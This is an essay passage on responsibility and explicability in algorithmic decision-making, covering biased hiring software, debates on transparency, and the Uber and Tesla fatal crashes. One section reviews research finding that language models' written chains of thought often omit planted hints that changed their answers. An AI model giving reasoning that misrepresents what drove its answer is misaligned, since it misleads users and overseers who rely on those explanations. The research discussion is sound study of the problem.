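Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager filling a senior post with the help of a program that ranks applicants. The program ranks April, a Black woman, too low because of her race and sex. If nobody is to blame, April is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster. Baum and colleagues find this hard to accept, since many people helped to set up the system that harmed her. They add that a manager who can be blamed has a motive to be careful.

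The second premise is based on how hard it is to blame anyone involved in making the system. Many companies may have contributed to it, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this particular ranking. It might even be the least biased system anyone could have built, in which case its makers seem to have done nothing wrong.

The third premise is a version of the knowledge condition. When you turned on the light and burned your neighbour, you performed one action that can be described in two ways, but you knew only that you were turning on the light. Likewise, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if a trustworthy body has accredited the program and he has no access to its reasons, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.

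Now suppose Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three because she has good grades, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The program leaves her out. Perhaps it is biased, or perhaps it ranks her lower because people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, and his own reasons are good but not conclusive. His choice to keep or drop her is therefore arbitrary, and even if he wanted to harm the company, he would not know which choice would do so.

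A recommendation from an opaque system adds nothing when the person in charge agrees with it. It could improve her decision when she disagrees but is unsure, yet without knowing the system's reasons, she has no basis for resolving the disagreement.

Herbert could look for the source of the disagreement if he knew the program's reasons. The program may have a fact wrong, such as April's years of experience, or give a fact a different weight than he does. If its main reasons are her college, her hobbies and her postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black and become suspicious.

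The form of the explanation matters too. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns only that the program would have recommended April without the bribe. The program may have treated the bribe as evidence of bad character, or merely as a reason to disregard her Yale degree. Herbert might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Herbert could compare the program's record with his own and defer to whichever is better. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but reply that the records may be equally good or hard to establish. In hiring, a company seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done. A trading firm can establish a record more easily because it can see how a share's price moved after each sale. A manager there could reasonably approve a sale that she does not understand, as long as the market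 still behaves as it did when the firm compiled the record.

Herbert also knows that such programs can hide biases. If he approves rankings for years without checking any, he knowingly risks other people's careers, and we blame people for that even when they cannot tell whom they will harm.

Baum and colleagues do not apply their conclusion to every machine. They think it may be permissible to leave a responsibility gap open if driverless cars prove clearly safer than human drivers in some conditions and an emergency leaves no time for an explanation. They reject this exception for autonomous weapons because the stakes are too high.

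### Does explicability make the AI redundant?

Robbins thinks a general demand for explicable AI is misdirected, because explanations are needed for decisions, and only for some of them. His daughter, for example, doesn't need to explain why she starts to dance. He also describes software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was about thirty seconds faster. Banning it because its decisions cannot be explained would lead to avoidable deaths.

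He says this software cannot cause harm, because the operator would be no better off without it. But he admits in a footnote that operators might stop suspecting a heart attack unless the software flags one. Joshua Brown's attention to the road in Florida seems to have lapsed in much the same way.

Some decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, do need explaining. Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only if someone can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. But a bank that can do this already knows what should count, for instance debt relative to savings and income relative to rent, so it can write those considerations into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

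Herbert's case suggests a reply. He would never have thought to list "people with these strengths soon leave", but he can recognize that it is relevant once he sees it in the program's output, much as a student can follow a proof she could not have found. Robbins anticipates this and answers that the company can then add the new consideration to its ordinary program. That works if the considerations are few and stay the same, but less well for a trading model that combines hundreds of weak signals and that the firm refits every month.

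A decision-maker may also know which factors should count without knowing how much weight to give each. A bank, for example, may be sure that debt and income both matter but not know how much income makes up for a given debt. Statistical models are good at estimating this. For loans, though, a simple model with visible weights may be enough, and to that extent Robbins is right.

### Are people any easier to see into?

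Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people demand a level of transparency from machines that they have never had from one another. A loan officer may decide largely on how much he likes an applicant in the first few seconds. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and the judge can say little about how she reached that view.

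Zerilli and colleagues suggest that we find people's reasons adequate because we ask for them at a convenient level. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, we accept that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, without asking for an account of her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, in which we explain behaviour by treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasts it with the design stance, which concerns how the parts of a thing work together, and the physical stance, which concerns what it is made of.

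Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms should have to provide only the equivalent of Mary's reasons. A car insurer might tell a customer that her night-time trips raised her estimated chance of an accident, and that she would have paid the lowest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They argue that the transparency we demand should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides, but they allow stricter rules for machines that become much more accurate and less biased than people.

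The double standard may arise because we mistakenly believe that we understand how other people make decisions. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, attributes this explanation to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise because what we cannot see in people is fairly stable, similar across people and relatively safe, whereas what we cannot see in AI systems varies with their data, design and goals, and changes quickly. For example, nobody can see into a tired driver's brain, but everyone knows roughly what tiredness does, and lorry drivers must take breaks because of it. We have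 no such experience of software that mistakes the back of a van for a roadside sign.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply differently, doubting that reasons at Mary's level are always enough. They discuss the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. From the intentional stance, the plane's stability software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. But investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Engineers can inspect and change such a design far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that we bear more responsibility for it. The point is sound, but it mainly concerns malfunctions, and details of the system's design would not help April much.

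Their other argument does bear on her case. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures using 1,200 inputs, one for the colour of each pixel. One of its decisive features might be

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the value of one pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to this. Engineers can fit a simpler model that behaves similarly for similar pictures, and Baum and colleagues suggest extracting reasons from models of that kind. But if nobody knows what the original feature means, nobody can verify that the simpler model captures it. Herbert might then receive a clear and sensible reason that had little to do with April's ranking.

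### Do AI models' written reasons explain their answers?

Large language models seem to offer a way around this problem because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

One common test plants a hint in a question, such as a remark that favours one option. If the hint changes the model's answer but the model does not mention it, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied this test to several families of reasoning models. When another AI model judged the texts, 69.7% counted as faithful, while a method based partly on matching patterns in the text gave 82.6%, so the measured rate depends a good deal on the scoring method. In every family, faithfulness was lower for hints that worked by social pressure than for hints that involved breaking rules.

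*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failure to mention a hint may also mean only that the reasoning is incomplete. Its experimenters generated 128 responses to each question and measured how the chance that at least one mentioned the hint grew with the number of responses. When the hint was a professor's recommendation, this chance reached almost 0.9 with sixteen responses for one small model but stayed below 0.5 for the others. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Someone in Herbert's position usually reads only one explanation.

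Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that if a step can be replaced with its opposite and the answer stays the same, that step was not a reason for the answer. However, *Why2Speak* (2026) found that merely disrupting the format of the reasoning changes what a model does, so such tests overstate how much the content matters. When its experimenters corrected for this by comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler, the content still had a modest but reliable effect.

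A model's written reasoning can contribute to its answer, but it is not a full record of how the model reached that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. In other cases, the model keeps writing long after it has reached an answer.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model followed its stated reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear relation between faithfulness and correctness. It also found that final answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain of them, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is a problem for anyone who consults a model's reasons because a case is close, since the model may be less certain in such cases and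 its answer less faithful to those reasons.

Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. They sampled thirty responses to each prompt and had an AI investigator flag anything unexpected. The investigator then edited the prompt in five to fifteen ways to see what made the behaviour more or less common. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, giving the wrong range for a random number. The names of two parameters had misled the model, since the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

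Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether another AI model could predict which edits would change a behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. These experiments used models that did not write out their reasoning first. When the researchers repeated the process on models that did, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning, and some cases in which that reasoning was unfaithful.

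Suppose Herbert's program is a language model that writes him a paragraph about April. He can treat the paragraph as a proposed justification and check whether she really has less experience than the other applicants and whether that matters. But her race may have affected the ranking even though the paragraph does not mention it. To find out, he could change the name and college on her application, run the program thirty times on each version and compare the rankings. This tests tracking directly and can be cheap. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost one or two dollars.

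A trading firm could run similar tests before the market opens, but not between orders, and a driver on the motorway cannot run them at all. A model's own account of its reasons would be weak evidence where motive matters, as it often does in market manipulation law.

### A right to an explanation

Explanations of this sort are for the person who uses the system. Robbins argues that a doctor, not the patient, should be able to assess a diagnostic program's reasons, because the doctor has the training and is in control. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that the people affected by a decision also have a right to an explanation.

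When a couple applied for Apple's credit card in 2019, the husband received a limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. The bank behind the card said it did not base decisions on gender, but a model can discriminate by gender without using gender as an input.

European data-protection law already restricts some fully automated decisions, and scholars have disputed whether it also grants a right to an explanation afterwards. Kim and Routledge argue that there is a moral right to one, based on informed consent. Companies ask for consent before they process people's data, but they cannot say in advance everything a learning system will do with it. The consent is therefore incomplete unless the company also gives people reason to trust it about what it cannot foresee, which it can do by being ready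 to explain itself later.

This supports rights to two kinds of explanation. People whom an algorithm has harmed or wronged may demand a remedial explanation, because they need it to know who should put things right, and because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened. Everyone else whose data the company uses may ask for an updating explanation, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company.

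For a simple model, Kim and Routledge can say quite precisely what the company owes. Suppose that it scores applicants with the formula

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

where each x is a fact about the applicant and each β is the weight that the model gives it. A general explanation lists the largest weights. An explanation of one decision lists the largest products of weight and fact. For instance, income might have a weight of 5 and length of credit history a weight of 2, both measured relative to the average applicant. Someone whose income is 0.2 above average and whose credit history is 3 below gets +1 for the first and −6 for the second. Income matters most in the model, but her short credit history is what counted against her. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that there is no such neat breakdown for deep neural networks.

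Kim and Routledge's argument suits the client who asked about the bakeries, since she entrusted her money to the firm. It applies less well to a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, or to a stranger on the other side of a trade, because neither consented to anything. Kim and Routledge suggest that the public may need explanations to debate policy, but admit that this may stretch the analogy with consent. It seems simpler to say that the pedestrian is owed an explanation because the car hit them.

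### Does a gap follow?

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap when nobody can explain a decision. Matthias thinks there is, because nobody had enough control over what the machine learned to do. Sven Nyholm instead argues that automated cars and military robots act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, and that responsibility should generally fall on those people. Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that military commanders can have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm to be responsible for that harm.

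In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Trystan Goetze proposes something weaker than blame. When a child breaks a window, we expect the parents to apologise, explain and make amends, even if they could not have prevented it. Goetze thinks developers and users have a similar relation to their systems. They should take responsibility for what a system does and replace it if nobody can explain its decisions, a requirement that would rule out many trading models.

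Peter Königs finds it unclear when responsibility gaps arise, and he is not convinced that they would have the bad consequences people fear. John Danaher goes further and welcomes some of them. People must sometimes choose between options that are each seriously wrong in some way, and responsibility for such a choice is a heavy burden. Handing the choice to a machine can relieve them of that burden. A doctor who has to give an organ to one of two equally deserving patients might be grateful for this.

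April's case is harder for both of them, because nothing about it was tragic. Someone should have treated her fairly, and she has reason to want an apology from a person who could have done so. A responsibility gap matters less when the victim mainly needs money. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested in 2015 that users of driverless cars should share the cost of accidents, for example through a tax or compulsory insurance. They thought it wrong to blame an individual user for failing to intervene if that person had no real chance to do so. The same condition applies to Nyholm's supervisors, and whether someone watching a partly automated car meets it depends on how well people can monitor such a car.

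## Two fatal crashes with a person supervising the car

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would not blame a user who had no real chance to intervene. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its operator had between two and four seconds in which she could have intervened, but she was looking down and didn't. She was the only person to face criminal charges over the crash. A year later, a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, had a clear view of the junction ahead for at least 1,000 feet but drove through it while reaching for his phone. A jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over that crash.

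### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her. The software did all the driving on a route that Uber had mapped in advance. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the sequence of events, mostly from the car's own data.

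| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her about 350 feet ahead. The car was doing 44 miles an hour, and the operator had just looked down. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software assumed that the object was standing still. |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | The software still assumed that it was standing still. |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | The software predicted that it would carry on along the lane to the left. |
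| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | The prediction switched back and forth as well. |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The software assumed that it was standing still and, a tenth of a second later, that it was moving along the lane to the left. |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | The object was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round it. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | The object was fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer round it. A one-second delay before braking began. |
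| About 1 | Bicycle | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned a gentle slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator took the wheel at 39 miles an hour. |

The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Until a fifth of a second before the crash, it was going as fast as it would have on an empty road.

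The labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was in the car's data for more than five seconds, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or moving along the next lane. The engineers had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could infer such a crossing from someone's speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

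Uber's engineers deliberately delayed emergency braking by one second because they were worried about false alarms. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. If the danger remained and braking within Uber's limits would prevent a collision, the car then braked. If such braking would not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gently, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

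The Volvo came with its own emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the standard system on, the car avoided her in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But a British test centre, Thatcham Research, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

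The changing labels were a failure of world-tracking, since the software never registered that a person was walking into its lane. The braking rule was a failure of reason-tracking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected a bicycle in its path, which is reason enough to brake, but it waited. The engineers had a reason for the rule, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in eighteen months and unnecessary braking would presumably have caused more of these collisions. But avoiding them matters little when the alternative is hitting someone at 40 miles an hour. In Tempe, automation probably gave people less control than the ordinary Volvo would have, though Mecacci and Santoni de Sio may be right that more automation can mean more human control.

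### What Uber left to the operator

Tracking applies to the whole system, including the person in the driver's seat, and Uber relied on her to supply what the software lacked. Uber trained its operators on a closed track with motorised dummies and taught them to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. So the company expected jaywalkers and prepared its operators for them, but it did not prepare its software.

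That is a defensible way to test unfinished software if the operator can do her job. Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. Footage from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to log events, but its records show no interaction at the time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

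Uber had made Vasquez's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to log events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Managers could check the video from inside the cars. They seldom did, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught eighteen operators breaking the rule against phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. The division had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations was supposed to cover the role.

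The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

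Vasquez was the only person from Uber who faced criminal charges. Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who was handling the case, announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

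### Is one traceable person enough?

Vasquez meets the tracing condition more clearly than Joshua Brown, the driver in the 2016 Tesla crash. Her training lasted at least three weeks and covered the software's limitations, and she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She knew that taking over was her job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only one such person, so the outcome traces back to her whatever her managers did or failed to do.

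That makes the condition too easy to satisfy. A company could meet it by training its most junior employee thoroughly and holding her responsible for everything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a more useful rule, that nobody should have more responsibility than ability. Uber let operators work alone in the car for four and a half hours before a compulsory break, and the NTSB describes people as very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures. Vasquez could have left her phone alone, but it is much less clear that she or anyone else could have stayed alert for a whole shift.

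Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, call this kind of responsibility nominal, because the driver who is given it may be unable to fulfil it. They also describe an "active responsibility gap", a risk that the people who design or use a system are not aware, capable or motivated enough to see their obligations for its behaviour. This fits Uber's management well. The engineers accepted gaps in the software because an operator would cover them, and the company then halved the number of people in the car. Each decision may have looked reasonable to those who made it, but somebody should have considered them together.

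### A Tesla in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on a two-lane country road that ended in a T-junction. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

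Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled on which claims could go to trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that the two sides largely accepted. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It did not warn him of any of them or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision and showed a visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor.

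In Tempe, the software never recognised a pedestrian. The car in Key Largo registered nearly everything that mattered but did not change its behaviour, so its world-tracking largely succeeded while its reason-tracking failed.

The failure is harder to judge than Uber's because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and the car was responding to one of his reasons, his wish to go faster. Some time before the crash, it had displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. The two sides disputed whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the automatic emergency braking. Under the two-rule algorithm in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's story, the car would have overruled McGee as it overruled Lucy in the fog, since he also wanted to get home without killing anyone. In 2019, most carmakers gave priority to the driver's use of the pedal.

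### What the driver knew and what Tesla knew

McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he had to watch for stop signs himself, and that he had known this before the crash. But he had also believed that the car would avoid crashes, and that if it came upon a parked car "it would stop and not hit it".

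A person can accept that driving is his job and still count on the car to save him if he makes a mistake. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought McGee had not worried much about dropping his phone because he expected the car to compensate. In terms of the tracing condition, he understood that others would hold him responsible but was wrong about what the system could do. As in Brown's case, the driver's knowledge did not match his responsibility, and Tesla could again reply that he was in a position to know better. In the manual on the car's touchscreen, Tesla said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and fully attentive drivers. The parties disputed whether McGee had read it.

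By 2019, however, Tesla could know much more about drivers like McGee. In the three months that he owned the car, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On his last journey he had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The order does not identify an employee who knew about McGee, and Tesla could have held these records without anyone reading them. But the tracing condition also covers people who are in a position to understand, and a company that collects such records has put someone in that position.

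The NTSB had also warned Tesla in general terms, by sending it and five other carmakers its recommendations from the 2016 crash. Tesla did not respond. Its lawyers pointed out that the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had rejected those recommendations. That partly excuses Tesla for not adopting them, but not for being unaware of the problem.

### The arguments at trial

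The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which disputes their argument. They said Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber, a business federation that supports Tesla on appeal, replies that none of these safeguards was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge of its day. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make a car stop unnecessarily and cause a collision from behind, a valid concern that Uber shared.

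The Chamber's reply is weakest on the choice of roads. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a country road. The same software limited cruise control to 45 miles an hour there because the road was not a highway. It evidently distinguished the two kinds of road, so restricting where drivers could use Autosteer would not have needed much new technology. Such a restriction would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, as the plaintiffs' own experts conceded, but he would have known that he was driving.

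The name "Autopilot" was also in dispute. A Tesla advertisement had said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within about a year human intervention would make the car less safe. NHTSA later found the name misleading because it implies that the driver is not in control. The evidence that these messages affected McGee is weaker. Nobody showed that he had seen the advertisement, and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase, though he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel. Cummings admitted that she had no study showing that the name confused drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Even if only 7% of customers believe this, a carmaker with hundreds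 of thousands of customers can expect many crashes.

By late 2023 NHTSA had much more evidence. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, which summarizes an investigation of about two million Teslas, counts 467 crashes and 14 deaths and says Autopilot's controls may be insufficient to prevent crashes caused by disengaged drivers. Tesla could not have known those totals in 2019, so they are stronger evidence about whether the design was dangerous than about how much punishment the company deserved.

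Tesla mainly argued that McGee caused the crash. Both sides agreed that he could have prevented it, and that he was better placed than Tesla to do so in the last five seconds. Alan Moore, another of the plaintiffs' experts, accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, as other drivers had done at the same junction. Bloom still let the jury decide the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings, but dismissed those about faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. As Stempel (2025) reported, she held that McGee's bad driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She allowed the warnings claim partly because information about the risks might be hard to find in a manual on a touchscreen.

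### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant and does not have to pay his share of the award. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* says the jury blamed the technology for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and then failing to warn him that the road was ending.

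The two sides dispute the size of the award. Before the trial, they had agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla read the cap as three times its own share of those damages, which would reduce the total award to $172 million. The plaintiffs read it as three times all the compensatory damages, which would put the $200 million in punitive damages well under the cap.

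In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

Much of the argument on appeal concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that these damages are meant to punish wrongdoing, yet the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The objection assumes that the more blame McGee deserves, the less Tesla does. The jury's percentages divide a fixed sum in compensation, but blame need not have a fixed total, since a driver can be reckless and a company can also be reckless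 in what it sells him. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish under Florida law is a separate question. The Chamber argues that it cannot have been, because the car met every industry standard of its time.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the people who oversee automated systems can absorb the blame for failures over which they had limited control. She compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that they protect the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who relied on the light.

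Elish's idea is that the person supervising a machine gets blamed despite having had little control over it. In Tempe, Vasquez was blamed, as Elish would expect, but she did have some control. Herzberg was in plain view, and Vasquez failed to notice her while a television show was playing on a phone that company rules barred her from using. Someone who did the same in an ordinary car would deserve blame, and nobody would try to blame the carmaker too.

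Elish's idea fits Tempe because Vasquez alone took the criminal blame. Uber had already caught this kind of lapse eighteen times, and its managers had the means to guard against it. Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Its engineers removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changed. Uber could have made most of these changes before the crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

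The Key Largo crash fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone less well. McGee was the nearest human and had more control than Vasquez, since he was pressing the accelerator. He also blamed himself from the start. If blame simply went to the nearest person, he would have taken all of it. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault, but it held Tesla responsible for the rest and punished only Tesla. Elish's idea describes Tesla's defence better than the verdict. Even if the appeals court rules for Tesla, McGee will not be a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have stopped the car and has admitted it.

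The outcomes differed partly because the proceedings were of different kinds. Arizona's prosecutors had to decide whether they could prove a crime, while the plaintiffs in Florida had to show only that a defective product contributed to their injuries. The outcomes therefore do not show that Uber was less at fault than Tesla. Uber was arguably more at fault, since it employed the person supervising the car, had a camera pointed at her, and had switched off a braking system that would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

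## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

The drivers in Tempe and Key Largo both stopped watching the road while software was steering. Their lapses fit a wider problem that psychologists had described long before anyone sold a car that could steer itself. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. The operator is there to handle the cases the machine cannot, and people are bad at waiting for them.

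### The control problem

As an automated system becomes more reliable, its supervisor finds it harder to stay engaged enough to take over when the system fails. Researchers call this the control problem.

Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Someone who has seen a system work a thousand times also starts to assume that it will always work, and turns to other things. Skills fade when people do not use them, so a supervisor may be out of practice when she finally has to act. She may also be unable to follow what the machine is doing. A trading firm's staff are normally in this position, because the program can make many more trades in the time they need to diagnose one fault.

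Experts suffer from the control problem about as much as beginners do, and training helps little. People detect more failures when a system fails often, so a car that drifted out of its lane every ten minutes would probably keep its driver alert. Complacency gets worse when the supervisor has other work to do at the same time, as Uber's operators did after the company merged two jobs into one.

Nobody has found a way to remove the problem, but designers can work around it. They can wait until the machine is so much better than a person that lapses in supervision hardly matter, or divide the task so that each part belongs entirely to the person or entirely to the machine. For some decisions, they can use a tool so plainly imperfect that nobody is tempted to rely on it. None of these approaches fits a level 2 car, because it drives well enough that its driver stops paying attention but still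 requires her supervision.

### How long it takes to take over

Most experiments on takeovers concern level 3 cars, which ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average takeover time in each study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers gave a mean of 1.14 seconds.

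The average response time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because some drivers take far longer than the rest. Drivers respond faster when the danger is urgent and more slowly when they have been doing something mentally demanding. Results from simulators can also differ substantially from results in real cars. Giving everybody a very long warning can fail too, since drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. This would require the car to monitor its driver closely, which would also have benefited most of the drivers in these crashes.

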